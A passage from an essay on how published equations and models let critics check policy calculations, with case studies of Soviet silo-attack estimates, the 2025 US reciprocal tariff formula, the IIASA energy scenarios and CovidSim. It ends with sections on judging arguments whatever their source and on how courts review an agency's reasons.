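Bunn and Tsipis used a public equation and public estimates of accuracy, yield and hardness. The 75% reliability figure was their own judgement of what was plausible. Leitenberg found enough open information on weapon effects for researchers to do such calculations, and thought the best public studies came reasonably close to the more detailed secret ones. According to Glasser, the Defense Department's versions drew on intelligence about individual targets, allowed for some silos surviving inside the lethal radius, and accounted for how long the pressure lasts. The last two refinements roughly cancel out.

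The main difficulty was estimating the accuracy of Soviet missiles, because the test results were secret and American intelligence had to infer them. Podvig traces how the estimates changed. In 1974 American agencies thought that the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads had a CEP no better than about 470 metres, and that a more accurate generation, at about 280 metres, might arrive in the early 1980s. After a panel of outside experts known as Team B challenged these figures in 1976, estimates put the first generation at about 400 metres. When tests of modified missiles began in 1977, the agencies put their CEP at 220 to 280 metres, apparently taking them for the next generation arriving early.

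Soviet documents that became available after the Cold War give different numbers. The first generation had a CEP of 650 to 700 metres. For the improved missiles, including the version of the SS-19 that Bunn and Tsipis analysed, it was about 350 to 430 metres. Putting 400 metres into the formula in place of 250, and changing nothing else, gives:

1 − (1 − 0.75 × 0.32)² = 42%

This is below even the 45% that Bunn and Tsipis got by assuming that everything went wrong. They had allowed for a 10% error in the CEP, but the true error was about 60%. They were right that the threat was greatly exaggerated, but they couldn't have found the main reason, because they had started from the same mistaken estimate as the people they were criticising. Critics who have a published equation still can't find out that an input is wrong if the evidence is in a foreign government's files.

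The published equations let Podvig put in the new numbers decades later and see exactly what they changed. Podvig concludes that Soviet forces barely reached in 1991 the ability that American intelligence had credited them with ten years earlier. The more accurate missiles, with a CEP of 220 metres, arrived in 1988, which fits Bunn and Tsipis's warning about the late 1980s and 1990s. So the people who worried were wrong about the date but had some grounds for expecting accuracy to improve.

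Critics can also use the formula to show that a claim is too strong, however accurate the missiles are. Podvig reports that in 1978 American intelligence projected that no more than about 17 of the 1,000 silo-based missiles would survive an attack in 1988 with two warheads per silo. If the attacking missiles are perfectly accurate, P is 1 and the share of silos that survive is (1 − r)². For that share to be no more than 1.7%, reliability has to be at least 87%. At the 75% that Bunn and Tsipis thought plausible, 62 or 63 missiles would survive even if no working warhead missed, unless the attacker could replace the missiles that failed. But the estimate was secret, so few outsiders could have done this calculation.

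Before Bunn and Tsipis published, a presidential commission had declared a disarming attack virtually impossible but still recommended putting new missiles in the old silos.

### The reciprocal tariff formula

The second calculation is even shorter, and all of its inputs were public. On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs of 10% to 50% on almost every country. The journalist James Surowiecki noticed that the rate for a country matched half of the American trade deficit in goods with that country divided by American imports from it. A White House spokesman denied this, saying officials had "literally calculated tariff and non tariff barriers". The Dispatch reported that he linked to the official method as proof.

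The method was in USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*, a short note from the Office of the US Trade Representative. The office looked for the tariff that would bring trade with each country into balance. It used four quantities:

- m, American imports from the country, and x, American exports to it, both for 2024.
- φ, the pass-through from the tariff to the price of imports.
- ε, the price elasticity of imports, which works like the elasticity of cigarette sales in the tobacco example.

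A new tariff Δτ raises import prices by φ × Δτ, which changes imports by ε × φ × Δτ × m. For imports to fall until they equal exports, this change has to equal x − m. The tariff is therefore:

Δτ = (x − m) ÷ (ε × φ × m)

The office set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. It had defined ε as negative, since people buy fewer imports when prices rise, so the 4 has to mean −4. Otherwise the formula would prescribe negative tariffs for countries that sell more to America than they buy. The product of −4 and 0.25 is −1, and the formula shrinks to:

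Δτ = (m − x) ÷ m

This is Surowiecki's ratio. The two Greek letters had no effect on any country's rate, so the White House's attempted rebuttal confirmed his calculation. If America imports $100 million from a country and exports $50 million to it, the result is 50%. The administration presented this as the barrier that the country imposes on American goods and set its own tariff at half of that, 25%, with a minimum of 10%. The Tax Foundation, a research group, noticed that the office had calculated what tariff would balance trade, but the administration used the answer as a measure of what other countries charge. Indonesia's announced rate of 32% implies barriers of about 64%, while its average tariff, weighted by trade, is 5.3%, according to World Trade Organization estimates that The Dispatch cites. Other barriers might account for some of the gap, but the formula contains no information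 about them.

### Changing 0.25 to 0.945

Two days after the announcement, Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger, economists at the conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI), found an error in one of the parameters. In *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025), they pointed out that the office had defined φ as the effect of tariffs on import prices but justified its value with evidence about retail prices.

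For that evidence the office cited Cavallo, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *Tariff Pass-Through at the Border and at the Store*, who had studied the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019. They found that tariffs passed through almost fully to the prices that importers paid, while the effect in American stores was more limited. For import prices, the value is 0.945. Since φ is in the denominator, correcting it divides every rate by 0.945 ÷ 0.25, or nearly four. For Vietnam, which faced 46%:

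46% × 0.25 ÷ 0.945 = 12.2%

The highest rate, Lesotho's 50%, falls to 13.2%. Any announced rate of 37% or less falls to the 10% minimum, including the rates for China, India, Japan and the European Union. Only twelve places would have faced a rate above 10%.

Two of the economists behind the study agreed with the correction. Alberto Cavallo wrote that it was "not entirely clear how they use our findings", and that a value close to 1 would make the tariffs about four times smaller. *Trump’s tariff formula used the wrong value in its calculations* (Confino, 2025), a *Fortune* article, quotes his comment. Brent Neiman, who had worked at the Treasury until earlier that year, responded in an essay, *The Trump White House cited my research to justify tariffs* (2025), which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted. He explained that, in the data, a 20% tariff had made importers pay nearly 19% more. The low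 figure the office mentioned came from prices at two retailers, and he did not know where the 0.25 itself came from. He wanted the administration to drop the whole policy or, failing that, to divide its results by four.

### The White House reply

An unnamed White House official answered after four days. AEI's *Trump’s Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025) reproduces the reply. The official argued that shoppers respond to retail prices: "Nobody chooses between a BMW or a Chevy based on wholesale prices." The official also said the office had been cautious in using an elasticity of 4, since 2 might be more reasonable and would have doubled the tariffs.

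The first point is true of shoppers, but it does not justify the calculation. The formula multiplies the response of prices to the tariff by the response of imports to prices, and both must refer to the same price. The office described its 4 as the response of imports to import prices. If that is correct, a 1% tariff reduces imports by about 4 × 0.945, or 3.8%. A calculation based on retail prices, which rise by only 0.25%, needs an elasticity of about 15 to give the same fall. Using the 4 with retail prices mixes two measurements. The official's defence also contradicts the office's note, which calls φ the elasticity of import prices.

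The second point is better, because the office's note did cite recent evidence for a long-run elasticity near 2. The table shows how using that value would change Vietnam's rate.

| Elasticity of imports (ε) | Pass-through (φ) | Vietnam's tariff |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.25 | 46% |
| −4 | 0.945 | 12.2% |
| −2 | 0.25 | 92% |
| −2 | 0.945 | 24.3% |

Combining the critics' pass-through with the official's elasticity gives a tariff of about 24%, twice the corrected figure but just over half of what the president announced. Corinth and Veuger replied that a method must be weakly grounded if its own defenders would double its results. That is a fair criticism, but it also applies to their 12.2%, which depends on an elasticity of 4.

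Later evidence supports the critics on pass-through. In *The Incidence of Tariffs*, Gopinath and Neiman found that 92% of the 2025 tariffs reached import prices. With the pass-through rate φ at 0.92 and an elasticity of −4, Vietnam's rate would be 12.5%.

### What the formula leaves out

Neiman, like Corinth and Veuger, corrected the formula to show that the rates were wrong even on the administration's own terms. None of them thought the corrected formula was a good one, and their deeper objections were to its structural assumptions.

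Balancing trade with each country separately is a strange goal. Neiman gives the example that Americans spend more on clothes from Sri Lanka than Sri Lankans spend on American medicines and gas turbines, a difference that reflects what each country is good at making and how rich it is. The administration argued that deficits lasting five decades show that something is preventing trade from balancing, and that no one could measure tens of thousands of barriers one by one. The second claim is reasonable. But a deficit can also come from investment flows or geography, and the formula attributes the whole deficit to unfair barriers.

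The formula also treats each country as if it were the only one facing a tariff. The office wrote that it assumed the effects on exchange rates and the rest of the economy were small enough to ignore. Neiman thought this assumption might be acceptable for a tariff on one small country but not for tariffs on nearly every country at once. When Japanese car parts face a tariff, buyers switch to Mexican ones, then switch back when those face a tariff too. Retaliation and a stronger dollar could also reduce American exports, which the formula holds fixed.

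The National Taxpayers Union, an American campaign group, objected to using a single year's data. It reported that *The New York Times* had recalculated the rates with averages for 2020 to 2024 and got considerably different results for several countries. The group also noted that Iraq's rate was high because of oil, which was exempt, so the tariff would fall on Iraq's other exports, which had not caused the surplus. The formula counts only goods, although America sells nearly $300 billion more in services than it buys.

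Nobody has established where the formula came from. The White House first credited the Council of Economic Advisers, whose chairman said someone else in the administration had suggested it. The director of the National Economic Council pointed to the trade office, and the Treasury secretary denied any part in it. Some people suspected a chatbot. Roberts (2025), in *Trump’s tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why*, also in *Fortune*, reported that *The Verge*, a technology news site, had asked several chatbots for an easy way to set tariffs and received largely similar formulas. This is weak evidence. Chatbots imitate what they often find online, as Gizmodo pointed out, and dividing a deficit by imports is an obvious idea that an official could have had without help. Derek Scissors, another AEI economist, suspected that officials had worked backwards from the high tariffs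 the president wanted. The critics could correct the pass-through without knowing where the formula came from, because the trade office had published the equation, the values and the study it relied on.

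## The case that published models were less open than they looked, and criticism less effective

Economists found the error in the tariff formula within two days because everything they needed was public. Sceptics think this case was unusual. They argue that institutes and governments have often published models that looked open without giving outsiders what they needed to check them, and that officials seldom changed course when critics found a fault.

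Complaints about access date back to at least 1977, when a federal audit team examined the Project Independence Evaluation System, an American government energy model. The team reported that the responsible agency had neglected documentation and testing, and that the public had almost no access to the models. Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, quotes the audit in *Models, Muddles and Megapolicies* (1983), which is mainly about the much larger IIASA energy study.

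### The IIASA energy study

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) opened near Vienna in the early 1970s so that scientists from East and West could work together during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union contributed the most money. In 1973 the institute began its first big project, a study of how the world could move from oil and gas to energy sources that would last. Wolf Häfele, who led the study, had directed a European project on fast breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they use. In *Collaborative Research in Energy* (2013), Richard Ormerod, who took part in the study while working for the British coal industry, calls Häfele a passionate advocate of breeders.

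More than 140 scientists from 20 countries put over 225 person-years into the IIASA energy project, on a research budget of at least $6.5 million, according to Keepin's *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (1983). Wynne puts the cost at about $10 million. The institute published the results in 1981 as *Energy in a Finite World*, whose technical volume has 850 pages.

The best-known results were two scenarios, High and Low, which described energy supply and demand in seven world regions from 1980 to 2030. The team produced them with three computer models. The first estimated energy demand. The second, MESSAGE, worked out the cheapest way to meet it, and the third estimated the investment, land, labour and materials this would require. A widely reproduced diagram showed the third model's results being fed back into the first, so that the calculation would repeat until all the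 figures agreed.

Häfele concluded from the scenarios and the rest of the study that the world had to move to breeder reactors, large solar plants and liquid fuels made from coal, and that it could manage this after 2030 if it started building soon. He called these conclusions robust and presented them in many speeches. In both scenarios, nuclear power would supply about 23% of the world's energy in 2030. Keepin calculated that this would require completing a large reactor every four to six days for fifty years.

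### Outputs that matched the inputs

Bill Keepin came to the institute in 1981 to work on the models. Wynne reports that Keepin's job was to simplify them. Keepin found that the models did so little that he dropped the job and investigated the scenarios instead.

MESSAGE is a linear programme, a method of finding the cheapest combination that stays within a set of limits. For one year's electricity, a simplified version is:

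minimise c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ + …

with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + … = demand, and each x no larger than its limit

Here x is the amount of electricity from a source and c is its cost. You can solve this without a computer by using the cheapest source up to its limit, then the next cheapest, until you have met the demand. In the study's figures, a kilowatt-year of electricity cost $85 from hydropower, $136 from ordinary light water reactors, $143 from breeders and $152 to $154 from coal.

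Keepin followed this recipe with a hand calculator and compared his results with the published scenarios. For the region containing Western Europe and Japan, his electricity figures in the High scenario were identical to the published ones up to 2010 and close to them afterwards. The match was even closer for fossil fuels. The modellers had capped the region's coal mining at 550 gigawatt-years in 1980, rising to 1,000 in 2015 and constant after that, and the model's output for coal mining was the same series of numbers.

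The growth of breeders also came from the inputs. For most new technologies, the team set the limit on construction with a single equation:

capacity added in this period = γ × capacity added in the last period + g

The resulting curve depends only on γ, g and the year in which construction starts. MESSAGE then built as many breeders as the limit allowed, so the speed at which breeders spread was an input to the study, not a finding.

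Readers of the book could have found hints of this, but only by comparing one part with another. The diagram showed a complete loop, but according to the text, the link from the third model back to the first existed only "in theory". By 1983 the team was using a different diagram, in which the analysts made the adjustments themselves and used the models for little more than bookkeeping.

Keepin said that he was criticising only the scenarios, and that many of the 140 scientists had nothing to do with them or disagreed with them. He praised the project's data on energy in every part of the world, which nobody had collected so systematically before.

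### A cost advantage of 2%

In MESSAGE, breeders initially cost more than ordinary reactors. The modellers had divided uranium into a cheap category, at $66 a kilogram, and a more expensive one, at $110. In the High scenario for Western Europe and Japan, the cheap uranium ran out in 2005. That raised the cost of electricity from ordinary reactors from $136 to $146, which was $3 more than electricity from breeders. A linear programme chooses the cheaper option however small the difference, so MESSAGE began building breeders as fast as it could for an advantage of about 2%, twenty-five years in the future. If breeders had cost 2.5% more, it would have started building them later.

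The date of the switch to breeders depended on how much uranium the modellers classed as cheap, and that amount was largely a guess. For Latin America, they classed 1.6% of the total as cheap. Keepin found that raising this to 8.7% in the Low scenario delayed the use of any breeders until after 2030.

A sensitivity analysis should have revealed the problem, but the one test of electricity costs that the book reported doubled all of them at once. The cheapest source therefore stayed the cheapest, and the test could not show what would happen if one source became more expensive than another. Researchers at the institute had run more useful tests on earlier versions of the model in 1974 and 1975. In one set, a technology's share of energy supply ranged from nothing to over 70% as the assumed costs changed. The later books and reports did not cite these findings.

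Keepin could show this partly because he worked at the institute. The input data came from a 570-page volume of documentation that the institute issued in 1982, a year after the book, and the outputs came from the energy group's printouts. In the input files for Africa and South Asia, he also found reductions in the cost of coal power that the documentation did not mention. These reductions seem to have limited the early construction of ordinary reactors, so that the model turned to breeders later.

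Dennis Meadows, who had led the World3 team, criticised the same models from outside in *A Critique of the IIASA Energy Models* (1981), without having their detailed documentation. *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways* (Cassen and Cointe, 2022) reports that he still concluded the models were "more an accounting system than a forecasting device". He was right, but he couldn't demonstrate it number by number, which Keepin did two years later.

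### The institute's reply

Häfele replied with Hans-Holger Rogner, who had worked on the models. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?*, Häfele and Rogner (1984) argued that Keepin had misunderstood what the models were for. The models kept a huge number of assumptions consistent with one another so that the team could judge whether the whole picture was plausible, and were never meant to forecast. The inputs came from years of earlier work, including coal experts' estimates of what each region could mine and ship. Once others had done that work, they wrote, it was unsurprising that Keepin could reproduce the answer on a calculator.

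Ormerod's memoir gives this defence some support. He remembers that most participants he talked to felt they had minor roles in a project whose conclusion was already fixed. But the audience was stunned when the modellers presented their final results. Even on the most optimistic assumptions, breeders could not multiply fast enough to replace fossil fuels, and the world would need vast amounts of coal and oil for decades. Ormerod thinks Häfele had to accept this because of the model. If so, the team learned something from a model that only added up its assumptions, which it had not noticed while choosing them one by one.

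Häfele and Rogner also found a real mistake in Keepin's test of the Low scenario for North America. Keepin had made nuclear power 16% more expensive and allowed what he described as 7% more coal mining, and he calculated that nuclear power would then disappear by 2030. But the 7% was the increase in the total allowed over fifty years. By 2030 he was allowing almost 40% more coal mining per year than the original limit. Häfele and Rogner put both versions into MESSAGE.

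| North America, Low scenario | Nuclear electricity in 2030 (gigawatt-years) |
|---|---|
| Published scenario | 491 |
| Keepin's hand calculation | 0 |
| MESSAGE, nuclear costs up 16%, coal limit up 7% | 160 |
| MESSAGE, nuclear costs up 16%, coal limit as Keepin had it | 17 |

They presented the 160 as a refutation because nuclear power did not vanish. Keepin had exaggerated, but the rerun confirms that modest changes in cost could overturn the scenario. With the smaller change in the coal limit, nuclear output still fell by two-thirds and breeder output by almost 90%, from 301 gigawatt-years to 37. Coal's contribution to electricity rose about sevenfold.

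Häfele and Rogner did not really deny this. They wrote that linear programmes are known to switch solutions over the slightest advantage, and that the case for breeders came from other parts of the study, which showed that ordinary reactors would run short of uranium after 2020 or 2030. That is a reasonable argument for breeders, but it doesn't come from the scenarios. They added that the dispute was at heart the old quarrel between supporters of large power plants and supporters of small-scale energy. Keepin said he was taking no side on energy policy, and whether his arithmetic is right doesn't depend on which side he favoured.

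The record of the scenarios is mixed. Leo Schrattenholzer, who had belonged to the modelling team, compared them with what had happened since in *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* (1992). He found that the Low scenario had followed the world's actual energy use well up to 1990. Its worst failure was nuclear power, where its figure for 2020 was at least three times what forecasters in 1992 expected. An assumption that passes through a model unchanged can still be a good guess, but the model adds nothing to its credibility.

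### How the models lent authority

Wynne at first thought Keepin's discovery only mildly interesting. He changed his mind when he heard that colleagues treated Keepin as a bright, naive young man who had laboriously learned what everybody in the field already knew, that the models were trivial. So Wynne looked up what the team had published. In one place it said that it had derived the scenarios from a linked set of models. Elsewhere, it called the scenarios a partial exercise with numbers and regretted that people paid them so much attention. Other experts Wynne consulted were surprised by how limited the models were.

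Part of the confusion was over the word "iteration". In a real iteration, a rule written into the model corrects the output and feeds it back until the figures settle, and another person can repeat the process exactly. The IIASA team mostly changed the inputs by judgement and ran the model again until the output looked satisfactory. Analysts often have to work like this, and Wynne did not object to judgement as such. But an outsider cannot repeat the team's process from the published equations, because only the analysts knew their rule for when to stop.

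Wynne argued that the team was claiming two kinds of authority at once without meeting the requirements of either. When it addressed governments, it relied on the idea that science is open for anyone to test. When a critic tested its work, it appealed to craft, which only experienced insiders can judge. Normally, open science has to survive checking, and craft has to earn trust through a record of good work. In the published version of his study, *The institutional context of science, models, and policy* (1984), he called such models "symbolic vehicles for gaining authority".

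This criticism is somewhat harsh on the book itself. Ormerod quotes the foreword's warning that the study bore the imprint of its authors, and Häfele's statement in the preface that nobody could defend its policy advice on a purely objective scientific basis. Careful readers therefore had fair warning, but people who heard the speeches or read the magazine articles probably had less, since Keepin noted that these did not emphasise the book's caveats.

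The institute itself issued both critiques as working papers. The journal *Policy Sciences* then published Keepin's *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984), Wynne's article and, later the same year, a rebuttal, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios?* (1984). Readers of the critiques could therefore find the reply in the same journal, unlike readers of Nordhaus's attack on World2.

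### CovidSim: the same numbers, and the right numbers

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson published Report 9, which estimated how different restrictions would affect the spread of COVID-19. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything in response. A week later the British government ordered a lockdown. The projections came from CovidSim, a program that simulates individual people who infect one another at home, school, university and work.

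Outsiders could read the report but not the program. Ferguson explained that month that it consisted of thousands of lines of undocumented code, which he had written more than thirteen years earlier to study influenza. They could check the most alarming figure anyway. The report gave the share of people who would catch the virus, 81%, and the share of those infected who would die, 0.9%. For about 65 million people, this gives:

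65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 = 474,000

Nobody outside the team could check how much each restriction would help, since that depended on how the simulated people met one another. The team released a tidied version of the code that spring. Some programmers attacked its quality, complaining among other things that it could produce different results from the same inputs. Stephen Eglen, a researcher at Cambridge, then reran the released version and reproduced the main results of Report 9.

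The most thorough test came from Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*. They also had access to the original code. With it they reproduced the results of Report 9 exactly on Microsoft's cloud computers, but could not do so on a Linux machine.

Reproducing a result means getting the same numbers from the same program and inputs. This rules out copying errors and unpredictable program behavior, but it doesn't catch consistent errors, such as a program multiplying where it should divide. Checking whether the numbers match what happened is a separate step, called validation.

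To see how far the output depended on uncertain inputs, Edeling and colleagues ran the newer version 3,000 times for each of two sets of restrictions, drawing the inputs from plausible ranges. They measured each input's share of the variation as:

share = variance caused by that input alone ÷ total variance

CovidSim has 940 parameters, and the researchers identified the 19 that most affected the predicted number of deaths. Three of these explained between half and two-thirds of the variation: how long people are infected before they become infectious, how much social distancing reduces contacts, and how long it takes to isolate a case. The output was two to three times as uncertain as the inputs, so if the inputs were typically uncertain by 10%, the predicted number of deaths would be uncertain by 20% to 30%.

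With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers chose 60 of the model's 940 parameters to vary at some point and kept 19 of those for the final runs. Many of the 940, such as those for vaccination, played no part in the COVID-19 simulations. The researchers didn't test most of the list, so "19 out of 940" makes their work sound more comprehensive than it was. Even choosing which parameters to vary would have been difficult for an outsider without the team's help, although all the parameters were by then public.

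CovidSim did poorly on validation. For one set of restrictions, Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths over two years. When Edeling and colleagues varied the inputs, the average number of deaths was almost twice what a single run of the newer version gave, and some runs gave five or six times as many. Even so, the range did not include the number of deaths the United Kingdom recorded. They then tried the settings that had produced the most deaths in Report 9, but these also fitted badly. In both cases the simulated epidemic started too late.

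Part of this gap comes from the assumed restrictions and starting date, not the program. Edeling and colleagues also point out that Report 9 had not claimed to predict the death count of the coming months. Its main advice, to combine several restrictions, looks less fragile than its figures. Six times the newer version's 9,500 deaths is 57,000, about a ninth of the 510,000 projected for doing nothing. The comparison is rough, since the researchers did not vary the inputs for doing nothing, but only a much larger error would make inaction the better choice.

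### What the damage estimates left out

A critic who has the equations, the data and the code can vary everything in them and still miss something the modellers never included. The political sociologist Lynn Eden described such a case in *Whole World on Fire* (2004). For more than half a century, American war planners estimated nuclear damage from blast alone and left out fire, though fire had destroyed much of Hiroshima.

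Eden did not accept the planners' usual explanation that nobody can predict fire because it depends on weather and on what there is to burn. She traced the omission to the Second World War, when the American air force concentrated on destroying particular buildings with explosives and gathered its experts and data accordingly. After the war, the same kinds of experts turned what they knew about blast into handbooks and standard procedures, and each new estimate started from those procedures. Because the government paid for little research on fire, it continued to look unpredictable. Researchers later developed methods for estimating it, and Eden reports that the military came close to adopting them in the early 1990s but did not.

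Leaving out fire could cause a large error. The area destroyed grows with the square of the distance, so if fire destroys buildings twice as far away as blast does, it destroys four times the area. Planners who ignored fire would overestimate how many weapons they needed. The error matters for cities and factories but hardly for missile silos, since fire does little to buried concrete.

Sensitivity analysis would not have revealed any of this, because a blast formula has no fire term for an analyst to vary. Some outside physicists did notice that the term was missing. Published equations help with this kind of criticism only by letting critics see that a term is absent, and critics still have to think of looking for it.

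### Did the criticism change any decisions?

Sceptics also argue that criticism came too late to matter. The table takes the best-known detailed criticism in each case.

| Calculation | In use | Main criticism | Delay | What happened to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World3 | March 1972 | 1973, the Sussex group | About 1 year | No single government decision depended on it; international bodies commissioned rival models |
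| Silo calculations | Late 1970s | November 1983, Bunn and Tsipis | About 5 years | The United States put 50 new missiles in old silos from 1986 |
| IIASA scenarios | 1981 | October 1983, Keepin | About 2 years | No known decision reversed; the institute produced a revised scenario |
| CovidSim | March 2020 | February 2021, Edeling and colleagues | 11 months | The first lockdown was long over; England was in its third |
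| Tariff formula | 2 April 2025 | 4 April 2025, Corinth and Veuger | 2 days | The president suspended most of the rates on 9 April |

The delays depend on which criticism one counts. Meadows wrote about the IIASA models in the year the book appeared, and programmers were arguing about CovidSim's code within two months of Report 9. But in both cases, critics took longer to show how much the assumptions mattered. They seem to have done this fastest where they had everything they needed from the start. The Sussex group did it in a year because the World3 team had given it a draft. Five cases can't establish a rule, and the tariff formula was also much simpler than the others.

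Even where a decision did change, the criticism may not have been the reason. The president suspended the tariff rates five days after two economists had shown that they were about four times too high, but he did so after steep falls in share prices and trouble in the bond market. The new rates also don't match the corrected formula. Under that formula China would have faced the minimum of 10%, but the president raised its rate to 125%. Vietnam, whose corrected rate was 12.2%, later got 20% after negotiations. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the tariffs did not authorise them, but that ruling concerned the president's powers, not the formula.

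The Scowcroft Commission, a panel that President Reagan had appointed to settle the argument about new missiles, reported in April 1983, seven months before Bunn and Tsipis published their article on the missile silos. The commission dismissed the danger of a disarming attack, and the article cannot explain that judgment because it came later. The commission wanted the new missiles partly to show resolve and to give the Soviet Union a reason to negotiate, so a better estimate of how many silos would survive was unlikely to change the decision.

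It is less clear whether criticism changed the IIASA scenarios. In its revision, the institute dropped the High scenario and cut what Schrattenholzer calls a massive overestimate of nuclear power. These changes are close to what Keepin's criticism would suggest, but Schrattenholzer credits events around 1980, including a second jump in oil prices and the accident at Three Mile Island. As a member of the original team, he had some reason to prefer that explanation, though the timing fits it at least as well as it fits Keepin's influence. Rogner presented the revised scenario in April 1984, four months before he and Häfele published their defence of the old one.

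World3 is the most encouraging case for the critics. Cassen and Cointe describe three large projects that followed it in the 1970s, for the International Labour Organization, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of rich countries. All three concluded that the world could avoid collapse, and used a standard production formula of the kind that economists had criticised World3 for lacking. But their sponsors wanted answers to *The Limits to Growth* and might have commissioned the projects even without any technical criticism. The new models also had no mechanism by which prices would lead people to choose one technology over another, although critics had attacked World3 hardest for its treatment of technology.

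There is also little sign that criticism stopped people from trusting models too much. Wynne observed in 1983 that policymakers increasingly relied on models even as they believed them less, and that some respected critics wanted a moratorium. This general distrust did little to stop people from using a particular model's results. By then, several large studies of energy and climate had taken the IIASA scenarios as their starting point, and questions about where the numbers came from tended to be dropped.

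### What the defenders can reply

People who favour published equations can accept most of these facts and still defend publication. Meadows and Keepin looked at the same models, and their results differed mainly because Keepin had 570 pages of documentation and a stack of printouts. Häfele and Rogner remarked that the documentation had been good enough for Keepin. That is a poor excuse for publishing it a year late, but the faults came to light because the team had written its assumptions down, and the mistakes of an adviser who had simply recommended breeders would have been harder to find.

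Written assumptions also let people check the critics. Keepin printed the data behind his test in an appendix, and Häfele and Rogner used it to find that his 7% was really almost 40%. Readers can see from the numbers in their rebuttal that Häfele and Rogner conceded more than their tone suggests.

The defenders can also say that reversing a decision is too strict a standard. A government rarely drops a policy over one wrong parameter, and often it shouldn't, because there may be other good reasons for the policy. Correcting the record still helps whoever makes the next decision. The IIASA team had committed itself to numbers for every region and fuel, so Schrattenholzer could say in 1992 which parts of its scenarios had failed.

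Criticism of later climate models had an effect, but slowly. In 1996 Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds argued in *Nature* that governments should put off large cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, because better technology would make the cuts cheaper. As Cassen and Cointe explain, this conclusion came partly from a model in which energy efficiency improved at a fixed rate, whatever governments did. The economist Michael Grubb and others objected that technologies get cheaper largely because people build and use them. If so, waiting for costs to fall would also delay the fall.

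This objection was to a structural assumption, and modellers eventually rebuilt their equations to deal with it. By the mid-2000s most models of this kind let costs respond to prices, research or use. In a common version, the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each time its total production doubles. The change took about ten years, and climate negotiations helped the critics by creating demand for more realistic scenarios. Cassen and Cointe also see a loss, because modellers had argued openly in the 1970s about how societies adapt and what kind of growth was desirable, and did so less as they became better at representing technology in equations. A reader now needs more training to find which parts of a model depend on a view of society.

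## The case for judging an argument whatever produced it

Critics need less training to attack a memo in ordinary prose than to attack a set of equations. Some people conclude that it hardly matters who or what wrote the memo. A reader can check its facts, ask if the conclusion follows from them and look for anything missing, whether an official, a lobbyist or a language model wrote it. The Institute for Government's comparison between checking a language model's work and checking a colleague's is an example of this view.

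A critic can find a doubtful fact, a weak inference and an omission in the imaginary tobacco memo without knowing whether its elasticity of −0.4 influenced the recommendation. The critic can look up that figure and find that it describes demand for tobacco, not duty-paid sales. The memo also argued that earlier duty rises increased revenue. Even if they did, the next rise might not, because smugglers may now have a larger share of the market. And none of the memo's reasons deals with smokers who switch to vapes.

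### How an idea arises and whether it is right

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how someone comes to think of a claim (the context of discovery) from the grounds for accepting it (the context of justification). A common example is the chemist August Kekulé, who recalled that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. The dream is not evidence about benzene. Chemists accepted the ring because it helped explain which compounds they could make from benzene, and it would still be right if Kekulé had made up the dream, as some historians suspect he did.

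Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy, a name Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel used in a 1934 logic textbook. Dismissing the tobacco memo because a chatbot wrote it would be an example.

Origin matters when readers have to take something on trust. If the memo's author calls the risk of smuggling "moderate" and offers no evidence, readers are relying on the author's judgement and have good reason to ask how reliable it has been. Most policy memos mix arguments of this sort with ones that readers can check. How much readers can check also depends on their time. A minister with ten minutes and a memo citing forty studies will take nearly all of it on trust, so judging an argument whatever produced it only works if somebody checks the argument.

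### People misreport their reasons too

Defenders of this view point out that people are often wrong about why they reached a judgement. The best-known evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have made a difference, almost everyone denied it.

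Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their judgements, so they work out a plausible cause instead. People may say they prefer a pair of stockings for its workmanship because its place on a table doesn't seem a plausible reason. In several other experiments, outsiders who only heard the situation described guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. Critics of language models worry that a model's stated reasons may also be plausible explanations rather than the actual causes of its answers.

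The stockings are a rather extreme case. They were identical, so shoppers had no good reason for their choice to report, and each shopper saw only one arrangement, so none could notice the effect of position. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller raised a related objection to Nisbett and Wilson's experiments in 1978. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report their thoughts fairly accurately while solving a problem, but less accurately when asked later. An official who talks through a revenue estimate while working on it probably reports their reasoning more accurately than a shopper explaining a hunch.

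The comparison shows that a government which accepted advice only from advisers who knew their own reasons would have to reject a lot of human advice. It doesn't show that people and language models are equally reliable, which researchers have to measure. Governments also take some account of the source when they judge human arguments. They make advisers declare their interests, and a health minister would want to know that a tobacco company had paid for a memo against the tax, even if every line was accurate, in order to know where to look for omissions.

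### How American courts judge an agency's reasons

American judges have applied a version of this idea to federal agencies since the 1940s. They review the reasons an agency gave and usually don't try to find out what its officials were really thinking.

*SEC v. Chenery* (1943) established that a court must judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency itself relied on. A utility company's managers had bought shares in it during its reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares for shares in the new company. The Commission based its refusal on earlier court decisions about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the refusal, and it would not consider whether some other reason might.

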